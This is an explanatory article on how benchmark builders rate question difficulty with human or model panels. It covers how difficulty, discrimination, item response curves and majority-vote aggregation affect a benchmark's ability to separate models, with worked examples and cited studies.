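# How human panels rate the difficulty of benchmark questions, and how difficulty affects a benchmark's power to separate models

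## What difficulty and discrimination mean for a benchmark question

An AI benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure and compare AI models. Its builders often have subject specialists write the questions and other people attempt them or judge how hard they are. The builders then combine the responses by majority vote, keeping the answer or label that more than half of the panel gives. Such a vote can determine a question's difficulty rating, its correct answer, or both. Builders also decide how many easy, medium and hard questions to include. Many choose a medium-heavy mix, in which medium questions are the largest group, because they expect these questions to separate strong models from weak ones best.

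That expectation involves two properties of a question, its difficulty and its discrimination. Both have exact definitions from the study of exams for people, and both depend on which group answers the question.

### Items, answer keys and scores

A benchmark is made up of items, each of which is a question or task with a rule for scoring it. The answer key, also called the gold label, is the answer recorded as correct. *Fluid Language Model Benchmarking* (Hofmann, Heineman and colleagues, 2025) defines an evaluation as three steps: selecting the items, scoring the model's response to each, and aggregating the scores. For ordinary accuracy, the evaluator uses every item, scores each response 1 or 0, and takes the mean. A model that answers 150 of 200 items correctly has an accuracy of 75%.

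The scoring rule belongs in the definition because it can change the result as much as the question does. Pall (2026), in *Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation*, gives the example of a model that works out a dividend correctly and writes "19,000 crore" where the key has "Rs. 19,000 crore". A program that compares the two strings scores the answer 0, so an item may look hard only because its scoring rule rejects correct answers. Pall ran twelve models on 406 items about Indian financial regulation and scored the same answers twice, once by string matching and once with another language model as judge. The two rankings had a correlation of −0.27, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero.

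### Three quantities called difficulty

Researchers use the word "difficulty" for three measurements. Rated difficulty is how hard people judge an item to be, whether or not they attempt it. It is usually a coarse label, or difficulty tier, such as easy, medium or hard. Human solve rate is the share of a stated group of people who answer the item correctly under stated conditions, for instance within ten minutes and without a search engine. Model solve rate is the share of a stated set of models that answer it correctly. Specialists in testing call the share of correct answers p or "item difficulty", even though a high p means an easy item. Some authors instead report the failure rate, 1 − p.

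Careful studies measure how hard people think a question is separately from how often they answer it correctly. *Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) reports two experiments with six participants on 240 questions. In one, participants answered multiple-choice versions of the questions, and researchers recorded how often they were right. In the other, participants rated each question easy or hard. ReliabilityBench, described in *From Human-Level AI Tales to AI Leveling Human Scales* (2026), also contains both difficulty judgments and success rates, from 189 residents of the United States and Britain. Only success rates can show that a question that looks hard has an obvious answer, or that most people get a routine-looking question wrong.

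All three numbers depend on the people or models tested as well as on the question. The human difficulty scores for the mathematics problems in E2H-AMC come from secondary-school students who sat the American Mathematics Competitions, so "easy" there means easy for pupils who enter mathematics contests. In *When Does Confidence Reveal Problem Difficulty?*, Bao, Cui and colleagues (2026) define difficulty as the share of eight named language models that fail a problem, and they stress that the figure depends on which models are in the set. *DARE* (2026), a study of software-repair tasks, likewise states that its difficulty levels describe the agents tested and could differ for another population of agents.

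A question's difficulty depends on the test conditions for models as well as for people. Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLMs Encode Their Failures* that a task that is hard on one attempt may be much easier when several are allowed. If a model has a 30% chance of success on each independent attempt, it has a 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, chance of succeeding at least once in five attempts. The same question can therefore be hard or easy for the same model, depending on what the evaluator counts as a success.

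Nothing forces the three measurements to agree, and human and model difficulty line up only in part.

### Discrimination, worked on a small table

Discrimination is how well success on an item separates stronger models from weaker ones. To compute it, an evaluator needs every model's result on every item, arranged in a table with models as rows and items as columns. The Stanford AIMS Lab's textbook on AI measurement calls this table the response matrix. The evaluator also needs a measure of model strength, usually the total score on the same benchmark.

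The table below is invented. It shows six models on four items out of a 20-item benchmark, with each model's total on all 20.

| Model | Arithmetic | Chemistry | Topology | History | Total (of 20) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 18 |
| B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 16 |
| C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 14 |
| D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| E | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 8 |
| F | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 6 |

Every model solves the arithmetic item and no model solves the topology item. The three strongest models solve the chemistry item. Two of the three weakest models solve the history item but only one of the three strongest does, which is the reverse of what one would expect.

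The point-biserial correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between success on an item (1 or 0) and total score. It can be written as

r = (M₁ − M₀) / s × √(p(1 − p))

where M₁ is the mean total of the models that solved the item, M₀ the mean total of those that did not, s the standard deviation of all the totals, and p the solve rate. In the table s is 4.32. For chemistry, the solvers average 16 and the others 8, so r = 8/4.32 × 0.5 = 0.93. For history, the solvers average 10 and the others 14, so r = −4/4.32 × 0.5 = −0.46. For arithmetic and topology r has no value, because one of the two groups is empty.

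An item's own point is part of the total, which pushes its correlation upwards, so many analysts correlate the item with the score on the rest of the benchmark instead. Here that lowers the correlation for the chemistry item from 0.93 to 0.91 and for the history item from −0.46 to −0.55. The correction is small with 20 items and smaller still with 2,000.

The other way to compute discrimination is to count the pairs of models an item separates, meaning that one model solves it and the other does not. If k of n models solve the item, it separates k(n − k) of the n(n − 1)/2 possible pairs.

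| | Arithmetic | Chemistry | Topology | History |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model solve rate | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.00 | 0.50 |
| Point-biserial correlation | no value | 0.93 | no value | −0.46 |
| Pairs separated, of 15 | 0 | 9 | 0 | 9 |

The pair count is easy to grasp and has a value for every item, even where the correlation is undefined. Pall used a measure of this kind and found that 148 of the 406 items, or 36.5%, separated no pair of the twelve models. But the count doesn't show which model in a pair answered correctly. Chemistry and history both separate nine pairs, yet the model with the higher total wins all nine on chemistry and only two on history. The count also depends only on k, so it adds no information to the solve rate and, unlike the correlation, cannot reveal a faulty item.

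A negative correlation is usually a reason to look at the item again. Truong, Tu and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Bugs and Where to Find Them in AI Benchmarks*, prove that if the total score captures all that the benchmark can reveal about a model's ability, every item must correlate positively with it. An item that does not may have a wrong answer key, ambiguous wording or faulty grading. Rodriguez, Barrow and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluation Examples Are Not Equally Informative*, found that the item with the most negative discrimination in a widely used set of reading-comprehension questions asked why demand for rentals had decreased, with the answer "demand for higher quality housing increased". In some tasks in *MTEB-BR* (2026), a Brazilian Portuguese benchmark for models that turn text into numerical vectors, 11% to 30% of the analysed items favoured weak models over strong ones.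 Truong and colleagues also show that a sound item can correlate negatively with the total score if it draws on a different skill from the rest of the benchmark.

Discrimination, like difficulty, depends on the group. The chemistry item has the best correlation of the four items, but if an evaluator drops models D, E and F from the table, every remaining model solves it and its correlation is undefined. Hambleton and Jones (1993) describe the general pattern in *Comparison of Classical Test Theory and Item Response Theory*. An item looks easier when the group is able and more discriminating when the group's ability varies widely.

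### The item response curve

Item response theory is a family of statistical models that try to get round this dependence. They give the chance of a correct answer from the solver's ability and the item's properties. For one item, the result is a curve with ability along the bottom and the chance of success up the side. The chance is close to zero for very weak solvers, climbs through a middle region and levels off close to one for very strong solvers. The two-parameter version of the curve is

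P = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

P is the probability of a correct answer, and θ (theta) is the solver's ability, on a scale with no natural unit that analysts usually centre near zero. The item's difficulty, b, is on the same scale, and a solver with θ = b has a 50% chance of answering correctly. The item's discrimination, a, sets how steeply P rises with θ around b. If one solver is a unit above b and another is a unit below, their chances of success are 88% and 12% when a = 2, but 62% and 38% when a = 0.5. An item with a = 0.5 therefore separates the two solvers much less than an equally difficult item with a = 2.

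Analysts estimate all these numbers together from a response matrix. Hofmann and colleagues fitted the two-parameter curve to the published results of 102 language models and found that many items with low a were mislabelled. Multiple-choice items often need a third parameter, because even a very weak model will sometimes guess right. *Comparing Test Sets with Item Response Theory* (Vania, Htut and colleagues, 2021) includes one, which raises the left-hand end of the curve from zero to the probability of guessing correctly.

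An item has the same curve whoever takes the test, but Hambleton and Jones note that this holds only if the model fits the data. Strong and weak groups fall on different parts of the curve, so the same item can have a different solve rate and point-biserial correlation in each group. For the curves used here, the model fits only if a single ability accounts for success across the items. This is a strong assumption for any one group, and a stronger one for a group that mixes people with language models.

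Evaluators can also draw a rough curve without fitting a statistical model. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) introduces OpenEval, a collection of item-level results that includes 66 models' answers to items from MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge. The paper sorts the models into six equal bins by their score on the rest of the test and plots the solve rate in each bin. For an item with a correlation of 0.84, the solve rate rose overall from the weakest bin to the strongest. It did not for two items with correlations near or below zero, and some models that did well elsewhere did worse on them.

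### Ceiling and floor effects

An item can barely distinguish between models whose abilities fall on the same flat end of its curve. A ceiling effect occurs when an item is so easy for a group that nearly every member solves it, and a floor effect when it is so hard that nearly none does. On an item with a = 1 and b = 0, models with abilities of 4 and 5 have success rates of 98.2% and 99.3%, so an evaluator would need a great many such items to tell which model was better. Vania and colleagues note that when the responses are all correct or all wrong, the data do not determine the discrimination parameter.

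Items reach the ceiling as models improve. MMLU-Pro was designed as a harder successor to MMLU, yet in the OpenEval data a substantial proportion of its items are very easy for 72 models released after June 2024. Floor effects are harder to interpret, since an item that no model solves may be very difficult or broken. Rodriguez and colleagues give the example of the question "who was the first president" with the key "Rajendra Prasad", who was the first president of India, though the question does not mention India.

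Difficulty and discrimination are therefore different properties. In the invented table, the topology item is the hardest of the four and separates no models, while chemistry and history have the same solve rate and opposite correlations. Real benchmarks also show only a loose relationship between the two properties. *EduArt* (Spinaci, Klic and Colavizza, 2026) tested twelve models on 871 art-history questions in seven formats. The hardest format, finding the wrong words in a text, had a mean solve rate of 0.23 and a mean point-biserial correlation of 0.45. Single-answer multiple choice was much easier, with a solve rate of 0.84, but had a higher mean correlation, 0.61. True-or-false questions were moderately difficult and had the lowest correlation, 0.25. Several formats gave partial credit, which makes the formats harder to compare, but the results don't support the idea that harder questions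 discriminate better.

The average discrimination for multiple-choice items leaves out 37 items that every model solved, because their correlations are undefined. The twelve models' accuracy on this format ranged from 29% to 97%, and the format mostly separated weak models from capable ones. The five best models scored between 94% and 97%, with overlapping margins of error, so the format could barely rank them despite having the highest average discrimination in the benchmark.

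## Choosing who tries or rates the questions

Builders usually want to know roughly how hard a benchmark's questions are before they run any models, so they have people try or rate the questions. Validators attempt a question without seeing the answer key, which gives a human solve rate. Raters judge how hard the question would be for other people, and the builder has to tell them which people.

A builder who chooses validators has to make four decisions that affect the solve rate: how much the validators should know about the subject, how long they may take, whether they can search the web and how much to pay them.

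### Judging difficulty without answering

Rating a question takes much less time than solving it, especially when the task takes hours. The developers who screened SWE-bench Verified, a set of software-repair tasks, estimated how long each fix would take instead of writing it. Much of the evidence on how accurate such estimates are comes from medical schools, where teachers can predict how students will do on an exam and then compare their predictions with the results.

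Hamamoto, Silva and colleagues (2020), in *Relationships between Bloom's taxonomy, judges' estimation of item difficulty and psychometric properties*, studied an exam that ten Brazilian medical schools gave their students. A panel of experts discussed each of 119 multiple-choice items and agreed on whether it would be easy, medium or difficult for final-year students. Easy meant that fewer than 40% would get the item wrong, medium 40% to 80%, and difficult more than 80%. When 771 final-year students took the exam, the panel's rating was right for 65 items, or 54%. Of the rest, 41 were easier than the panel expected and 13 harder. The paper cites an earlier study by Kibble and Johnson that found a 48% match.

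The panel's tiers matched the actual ones for 54% of the items, but someone who called every item easy without reading it would have been right at least 62% of the time, because at least 74 of the 119 items were easy. That minimum comes from the paper's other figures, since its counts of the actual tiers add up to more than 119 and at least one must be a misprint. On average, students did do worse on the items the panel had rated harder. They gave wrong answers to 28% of the items it had called easy, 37% of the medium ones and 49% of the difficult ones, though the gap between medium and difficult was small enough to be chance.

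Teachers at a South Korean medical school had a harder task, because they had to predict the percentage of students who would answer each item correctly. Lee, Yune and colleagues (2024) compared these predictions with the results in 2016 and 2018. The average prediction was close both times, at 67% against an actual 61% in 2016 and 67% against 64% in 2018. But the teachers could barely tell which items were harder. The correlation between predicted and actual solve rates was 0.069 across 290 items in 2016 and 0.144 across 316 items in 2018, after further training in which the teachers reviewed their earlier mistakes. Even the higher correlation means that the predictions accounted for about 2% of the variation in actual solve rates. The study had no untrained comparison group, and both the items and the students had changed, so the improvement may not be due to the training.

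The Brazilian panel underestimated how well students would do and the Korean teachers overestimated it, so a benchmark builder can't fix such ratings with a standard correction. Medical exams may be unusually hard to rate, however, because all their items target the same kind of student. Raters should find it easier to sort the questions in a benchmark that runs from school arithmetic to research topology.

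Language models can also rate how hard questions are for people. In *What Makes Medical Examination Items Difficult?*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) asked twelve models to estimate the difficulty of items from two American licensing exams, one for physicians and one for physician assistants. The best model, Claude Opus 5, achieved a rank correlation with the true difficulties of 0.44 on 201 physician items and 0.49 on 158 physician assistant items. The winning system in a 2024 contest on the physicians' exam achieved about 0.25. The Korean teachers rated different items, so these figures don't show that models are better judges than teachers. Xiong and colleagues also describe a much higher correlation, 0.87, from work by Razavi and Powers on 5,170 mathematics and reading items for young schoolchildren. In that work, a language model scored each item on features that experts had chosen,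 and a statistical model used those scores to predict difficulty.

Xiong and colleagues also had Claude Opus 5 study items of known difficulty and describe what the hard ones had in common. Length and the number of options mattered little. One of the harder items asks which condition in a patient's history rules out a copper contraceptive device. The answer is Wilson disease, in which copper builds up in the body. The item requires a fact that courses rarely cover rather than a long chain of reasoning, so a rater who happens to know the fact could easily think the question is simple.

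Some builders set the tiers in advance and then have people attempt a sample as a check. Mozafari, Mousavinasab and Jatowt (2026) did this for PARSE, a set of 10,800 questions in Persian. GPT-4o wrote the questions in batches of thirty, with instructions to make ten easy, ten medium and ten hard, so the tiers reflect intended difficulty. Three annotators then answered 270 of the questions without seeing the tiers. Their accuracy was highest on easy questions and lowest on hard ones for all three question types: yes-or-no, multiple-choice and short-answer. The tiers seem to differ in average difficulty, but the sample had only 30 questions for each combination of type and tier. Many individual labels can also be wrong even when the averages fall in the right order, as happened with the Brazilian panel.

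### Crowd workers with a time limit

When people attempt the questions, the meaning of a wrong answer depends on who gave it. If specialists get a question wrong, either it is hard by the standards of their field or the answer key is wrong. If a skilled person from another field gets it wrong, the question probably requires special training. Crowd workers, whom benchmark builders hire online for small paid tasks, are usually the cheapest to recruit, but their mistakes are the hardest to interpret because a worker may lack the knowledge, misread the question or not try.

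Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) designed a procedure for *QuALITY* that removes much of this ambiguity. The test asks multiple-choice questions about stories and articles of up to 6,000 words, so workers can find most of what they need in the text itself. The researchers wanted questions that require understanding the whole text, and they reasoned that if a person can find the answer by skimming or searching for a keyword, a program probably can too. They therefore tried out each question on people who had time only to skim or search.

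The researchers recruited workers through Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for online tasks. Of 148 people who took a paid reading test, 45 passed. Each question went to five of them, in a step the paper calls speed validation. A worker first read the question and its four options, with no time limit and no access to the text. The worker then pressed a button to reveal the text and had 40 seconds to skim it or search for words. After that, the text disappeared and the worker had 5 more seconds to choose an answer. Running out of time counted as a wrong answer.

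Workers earned $2.25 for each set of ten questions plus $0.20 for every correct answer, which came to just over $17 an hour. In each set, the researchers included one catch question written to be answerable with a quick search, such as who spoke a particular line. Workers answered 83.8% of the catch questions correctly, so lack of effort can't explain most of their mistakes on the other questions. The researchers removed anyone who scored below 50% on the catch questions in a round.

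A question counted as HARD if at least three of the five timed workers got it wrong. To enter the benchmark, a question had to pass an untimed check, in which workers read the whole text and a majority had to agree on the answer and call the question clear. Of the final 6,737 questions, 3,360 (49.9%) are HARD. Question writers earned a $1.20 bonus for each HARD question that passed the untimed check.

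Pang and colleagues considered the more common method of letting writers test their questions against a model. They rejected it partly because models in 2021 did so badly on these texts that writers would have learned almost nothing from their failures. Testing questions on people was more useful, since a writer can work out what someone in a hurry would miss.

HARD therefore means only that most of the workers could not find the answer in 45 seconds. With unlimited time, a majority of three new readers chose the keyed answer for 89.1% of the HARD questions they saw and 97.0% of the others. HARD questions made up 54.7% of the questions on fiction from Project Gutenberg (a library of free books), 40.0% of those on articles from *Slate* magazine, and 26.2% of those on the remaining texts.

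The HARD label is only a weak sign that a question needs the whole text, which was the property the researchers were looking for. Workers who had read everything also judged how much of the text each question required. They thought at least a third of it was necessary in 26.1% of their judgements on HARD questions, against 21.7% for the rest. But they hardly agreed with one another on these ratings, which scored 0.12 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Their answers to the questions were far more consistent, scoring 0.71.

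The standard for HARD also shifted during the project. Average accuracy under the time limit rose from 39.5% in the first of six rounds to 58.4% in the last, and the researchers think workers were getting better at searching. If each of the five workers had the average chance of success, a question would have a 69% chance of being labeled HARD in the first round and a 35% chance in the last. Two equally difficult questions could easily get different labels because workers saw them at different times. A benchmark builder can reduce this problem by training the workers before the real questions begin, or by mixing questions from all the writers into every round.

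In 2021 most of the best language models could read only a few hundred words at once, so Pang and colleagues gave several of them excerpts instead of the full text. A separate program chose the excerpts by comparing each sentence of the text with the question. The table shows some of the scores in per cent, where guessing would score 25.

| Who answered | All questions | HARD questions |
|---|---|---|
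| DeBERTaV3-large, with excerpts | 55.4 | 46.1 |
| RoBERTa-large, with excerpts | 51.4 | 44.7 |
| Longformer-base, with as much text as fitted | 39.5 | 35.3 |
| DeBERTaV3-large, question and options only | 43.3 | 38.2 |
| People with no time limit | 93.5 | 89.1 |

The highest HARD score was 46.7%, for DeBERTaV3-large with a different way of choosing excerpts. Models that did better than guessing scored lower on the HARD questions, as people had. The best overall system's scores imply an accuracy of about 64% on the other half of the questions, 18 points above its score on HARD. But DeBERTaV3-large also did worse on HARD questions when it never saw the text, so skimming can't explain the whole difference. The answers to some questions can probably be guessed from the options, and timed workers would have guessed those correctly too. Models can now read texts of this length whole, so the scores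 are of historical interest.

### Skilled non-experts with web access

GPQA, a set of 448 multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry, reverses nearly all of QuALITY's conditions. David Rein and colleagues wanted questions that intelligent people would get wrong even with plenty of time and a search engine. Specialists wrote the questions, and three skilled people from other fields attempted each one. These non-expert validators could use the web and earn large bonuses for correct answers. They spent an average of more than 35 minutes on each question.

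They nevertheless answered only 34% of the questions correctly, according to *Sanity Checks for Long-Form Hallucination Detection* (Zollicoffer, Vu and colleagues, 2026). With four options, guessing gives 25%. A standard correction for guessing, which Lee and colleagues also use, is (kP − 1)/(k − 1), where k is the number of options and P is the solve rate. This lowers 34% to 12%, so if the validators guessed at random whenever they were stuck, they knew or found the answer about one time in eight.

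Rein and colleagues wanted the validators to fail because they planned to use the questions to study scalable oversight, the problem of supervising AI systems that know more than their supervisors. In a typical experiment, a person tries to reach the right answer with the help of a model that may be wrong or misleading. The person must be unable to find the answer alone, or the experiment doesn't test supervision. The researchers must also have a trustworthy answer, or they can't tell whether the supervision worked. Questions that specialists can answer and outsiders cannot, even with a search engine, meet both conditions.

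Outsiders' low solve rate shows a gap in expertise, since they got 34% of the questions right and specialists in the relevant field got 65%. The questions aren't necessarily hard for a language model, which has trained on text from all three sciences, unlike a physicist looking up organic chemistry. Zollicoffer and colleagues report that when GPQA came out, GPT-4 scored 39% on Diamond, a subset containing only questions most non-experts got wrong. Later models have done much better, while the human scores have stayed the same.

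Validation on this scale is expensive. GPQA cost about $120,000, excluding the salary of the researcher in charge. The builders paid specialists almost $100 an hour on average, and their rough breakdown for one question is as follows:

| Step | People | Minutes each | Total minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Writing the question | 1 | 30 | 30 |
| Expert validation | 2 | 15 | 30 |
| Non-expert validation | 3 | 20 | 60 |
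| Total | 6 | | 120 |

That is about $200 a question at the average rate. The non-experts took well over the 20 minutes in GPQA's breakdown, partly out of interest and partly because of the bonuses. Dividing the full cost by the 448 questions gives about $270 each, compared with $9.10 for a question in QuALITY, including the ones its builders threw away. Non-expert validation takes up half of the time in GPQA's breakdown. A builder who only wants to know whether the answers are right, or whether models find the questions hard, could spend that money better on more specialists or on running models.

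### Models as the panel

Some benchmark builders run a few models on the questions and base the difficulty tiers on the results. This is quick and cheap, and it measures difficulty for the kind of system the benchmark will test. However, the cut-offs between tiers vary considerably.

*MLB* (He, Bi and colleagues, 2026) used five models to rate the difficulty of questions for a benchmark of clinical tasks in Chinese. A multiple-choice question is easy if all five models answer it correctly, medium if four do and hard if three or fewer do. *RealMath* (Zhang, Petrui and colleagues, 2025) used four older models to rate mathematics questions drawn from research papers and an online forum. A question there is easy if three or four models solve it, medium if one or two do and hard if none does. A larger share of the panel must therefore solve a question in *MLB* than in *RealMath* for it to count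 as easy (100% against 75%) or medium (80% against 25%).

MLB uses another rule for open-ended questions without a standard answer. Two copies of GPT-4o score each response from 0 to 1, and a physician steps in if their scores differ by more than 0.25. MLB rates the question easy if the five models average above 0.7, hard if they average below 0.6, and medium otherwise. The medium band is only 0.1 wide, so slightly stricter scoring by GPT-4o could move a question from easy to hard.

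Another problem arises when a model used to set the difficulty tiers is also evaluated on the benchmark. Citrus1.0, a medical model, is one of the five models on MLB's panel and one of the ten that He and colleagues evaluate. A multiple-choice question can be rated easy only if Citrus1.0 answered it correctly, so Citrus1.0's score on easy questions should be close to perfect unless its answers change from one run to the next. This does not apply to the other nine models. The simplest remedy is to keep the panel separate from the evaluated models, as RealMath does.

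RealMath also shows how a newer model performs on questions whose difficulty ratings are based on the results of a panel of older models. On the questions from mathematics papers, OpenAI's o3 solved 97.5% of the easy questions, 81.4% of the medium and 27.9% of the hard. On the 111 questions from computer science papers, it solved 71.4% of the easy (10 of 14), 75% of the medium (15 of 20) and 31.2% of the hard (24 of 77). The reversal between easy and medium means little, because one more correct answer on an easy question would have restored the expected order. The result on the hard questions is more informative, because none of the four panel models had solved any of those 77 hard questions.

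Difficulty labels based on models' answers become less useful as models improve. "Hard" in RealMath means that four particular models failed, which remains true of those models but tells readers less about newer ones. A stronger panel would move many questions into easier tiers, and eventually nearly all of them would be easy. The panel can also be too weak, a problem Pang and colleagues faced in 2021. Benchmark builders who use models to rate questions should therefore publish the models' names and versions with the tiers, and regrade the questions when new models arrive.

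Human judgement may not reliably show how hard a task is for models. Ivan Bercovich reviews submissions to Terminal Bench, a benchmark in which AI agents carry out tasks by typing commands into a computer. In *What Makes a Good Terminal-Agent Benchmark Task* (2026), he writes that many tasks he reviewed for the second version seemed reasonable then but would be too easy now. The third version's rules define difficulty by what is hard for a human expert. He considers this a sensible starting point but doubts that it carries over reliably to models. An agent can cross-reference a million lines of computer logs in seconds, which would take a person days, but it may get stuck in a text editor that a person would find straightforward. He recommends running several capable models on every task and reading the records of their failures, since a model may fail because the instructions are unclear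 or the scoring is unfair.

### What each panel can support

The table compares the main designs. The row for specialists covers GPQA's expert validators.

| Panel | What it measures | What it can support | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raters who do not answer, as in Hamamoto and colleagues | Expected difficulty for a stated group | A rough ordering of large groups of questions | The tier of any single question |
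| Validators who check tiers set in advance, as in Mozafari and colleagues | Accuracy in each intended tier | A claim that the tiers differ on average for people like the validators | Whether individual labels are right |
| Crowd workers with a time limit, as in Pang and colleagues | Whether a quick search finds the answer | Removing questions that people can answer by skimming | Difficulty for careful readers, or for models that read the whole text |
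| Skilled non-experts with web access, as in GPQA | Whether general skill and searching are enough | Experiments on supervising systems that know more than their supervisors | Difficulty for specialists or models |
| Specialists in the subject | Whether trained people reach the recorded answer | A check on the key and a standard for comparing models with experts | Difficulty for the public or for models |
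| A fixed set of models, as in Zhang and colleagues | The solve rate of those models at that time | Sorting questions for models of similar ability | Difficulty for people or for later models |

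## Turning the panel's votes into a difficulty label

A benchmark builder usually has only three to five attempts or ratings for each item and has to reduce them to one difficulty tier. With so few attempts, luck has a large effect on the result. Raters also disagree about what "medium" means.

### Labels from three or five attempts

Suppose that a share q of all possible validators would solve an item and the builder picks three of them at random. If the item counts as hard when at least two of the three fail, it gets that label with probability

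(1 − q)³ + 3q(1 − q)²

The first term is the chance that all three fail. The second is the chance that exactly two fail, which can happen in three ways, depending on who succeeds. The table shows the results for this panel and for a panel of five that calls an item hard after three failures, as QuALITY's did.

| Share of the population that would solve the item | Called hard by three validators | Called hard by five |
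|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 84% | 90% |
| 0.40 | 65% | 68% |
| 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.60 | 35% | 32% |
| 0.80 | 10% | 6% |
| 0.90 | 3% | 1% |

When q is 0.60, most of the population can solve the item, so it should not be labeled "hard". A panel of three validators still labels it hard 35% of the time, and adding two more barely reduces the error. The builder would need about 65 validators to bring the error below 5%. Small panels are much more accurate on items that nearly everyone or almost no one can solve.

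The top row (q = 0.25) describes a four-option question that nobody can answer, so everyone guesses. With three validators, about one such question in six is not labeled hard, because at least two of them guess correctly. With five validators, the share is about one in ten.

These figures assume that the builder draws new validators for each item. If the same three people attempt the whole benchmark and one is a good chemist, all the chemistry items will look easier than they are, and adding more of them will not correct the error.

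### Why hard items look easier to a second panel

If 1,000 items each have a solve rate of exactly 60%, a panel of three will call about 352 of them hard, and its members will succeed in only 27% of their attempts on those items. A second panel will succeed in about 60% of its attempts on the same 352, because the builder selected items on which the first panel had bad luck, not items that were harder than the rest.

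In a real benchmark the items differ in difficulty, so the effect is smaller. Suppose half the items have a solve rate of 80% and the other half 40%. The expected results are as follows.

| | Items the first panel called hard | All other items |
|---|---|---|
| Solve rate in the first panel | 23% | 82% |
| Solve rate in a second panel | 46% | 69% |

The hard items really are harder, but the gap shrinks from 59 points to 23. A second panel of three would label only 57% of the first panel's hard items hard. This is regression to the mean, and it affects any subset of questions that builders select because validators got them wrong, including GPQA's Diamond questions. The validators' score on such a subset therefore understates what similar people could do. An unbiased human solve rate has to come from people whose answers weren't used to select the questions.

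### Ties and the pull toward medium

Three raters choosing among three tiers can each pick a different one, which leaves no majority. If each rater picked a tier at random with equal chances, this would happen in 6 of the 27 possible combinations, or 22% of the time. The builder's rule for these ties can change the mix of difficulties considerably, as the table shows for random ratings.

| Rule | Easy | Medium | Hard | No label |
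|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority, with ties dropped | 26% | 26% | 26% | 22% |
| Majority, with ties broken at random | 33% | 33% | 33% | 0% |
| Median | 26% | 48% | 26% | 0% |
| Average, rounded to the nearest tier | 15% | 70% | 15% | 0% |

Under the median rule, an item rated easy, medium and hard by three raters is labeled medium. Averaging produces even more medium labels, because two easy ratings and one hard rating also round to medium. The median rule favors medium more strongly as the panel grows, and five raters choosing at random would label 58% of items medium. A builder who wants a medium-heavy mix may therefore seem to have achieved one even when the ratings contain no information, so the distribution of tiers is not evidence that the raters were well calibrated.

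Labels based on validators' attempts can have the same effect. Some builders might call an item easy if all three validators solve it, hard if none does, and medium otherwise. If the items' true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, half the items will be labeled medium.

Breaking ties at random avoids the pull but makes some labels arbitrary. *JUDGEBERT* (2025) used this method when annotators judged how simple a legal text was. In other studies, raters who disagree reconsider their ratings. For *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (2025), three people rated each of 900 items on a scale from 0 to 5+. When their lowest and highest ratings were at least two levels apart, they discussed the item until they agreed. In *AI in medical education*, experts rated anatomy questions as easy, moderately difficult or difficult, and an expert whose rating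 differed from the others' could change it or keep it.

Discussion can correct a rater's misreading of a question, but it can also let the most confident rater decide the outcome. Builders should keep the original ratings, because ratings that people have revised to match each other can't show how well they first agreed. *General Scales* measured agreement among its raters before the discussion.

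### What a majority vote leaves out

Items count as hard whether two or all three validators fail them, but these two groups probably differ quite a lot. If true solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average solve rate is 20% for items that no validator solves, 40% for items that one solves, and 60% for items that two solve. Items with one success are therefore as close on average to items with two as to items with none, yet they share a label only with the latter.

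The simplest remedy is to publish the count with the label, which requires no new data. Readers can then choose different cutoffs between tiers, or pool items into groups large enough to give a reliable solve rate.

The builder can number the tiers and report the unrounded average rating. This treats the steps from easy to medium and from medium to hard as equal, which they may not be. A rater who tends to call questions hard will also raise the average of every question they rate. Using more levels helps preserve differences of degree. In *PhyGround*, Lin, Akbari and colleagues (2026) had people rate the physical realism of AI-generated videos from 1 to 5, because a yes-or-no judgement would put slight and severe flaws in the same category.

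Their results also show that averages over many items can be stable even when individual ratings are not. Two annotators agreed on which of two videos was better in 73% of comparisons. Yet leaving out a random 30% of the 352 annotators typically moved a video generator's average score by only 0.033 points. With 20 annotators, the typical shift was 0.204.

Three votes are also too few to show how divided people are about an item. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) trained models to predict the spread of human votes, using different numbers of annotators. With three annotators, the models achieved 81% of the possible benefit in matching the real vote shares, but only 51% in identifying the items that divide people. It took 20 annotators to raise the second figure to 89%.

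### Comparing questions in pairs

Raters may find it easier to decide which of two questions is harder than to place one question on a scale. A strict rater and a lenient one can give the same answer, because they don't have to agree on where medium begins. Attali, Saldivia and colleagues (2014) argued for this comparative method in *Estimating Item Difficulty With Comparative Judgments*, after experts who rated exam items one at a time had produced mostly disappointing results.

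To turn the comparisons into scores, analysts often use the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item i a difficulty score θᵢ and sets the probability that a judge picks item i as harder than item j to

P = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θᵢ − θⱼ)))

Two items with equal scores each have a 50% chance of being judged the harder one, and an item one unit above another has a 73% chance. A computer finds the scores that best fit all the comparisons. Being judged harder than a difficult item therefore raises a score more than being judged harder than an easy one, and the scores of two items can be compared even if no judge saw them together.

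The best recent test of the method used language models as judges. In *LLMs as Judges and Examinees for Medical Item Difficulty Prediction*, Xiong, Walker and Jiang (2026) had six models judge items from the physicians' and physician assistants' exams used in their other study. Each model rated the items from 0 to 100 and compared each item with at least 40 others. The models judged every pair in both orders, and if a model's answer changed with the order, each item got half a win. On the physicians' exam, the best model's rank correlation with true difficulty was 0.42 from comparisons and 0.35 from ratings. On the physician assistants' exam, it was 0.44 and 0.41. Comparisons gave the higher correlation in eleven of the twelve combinations of model and exam. The exception was a weak model, whose correlation was 0.15 from ratings and 0.06 from comparisons.

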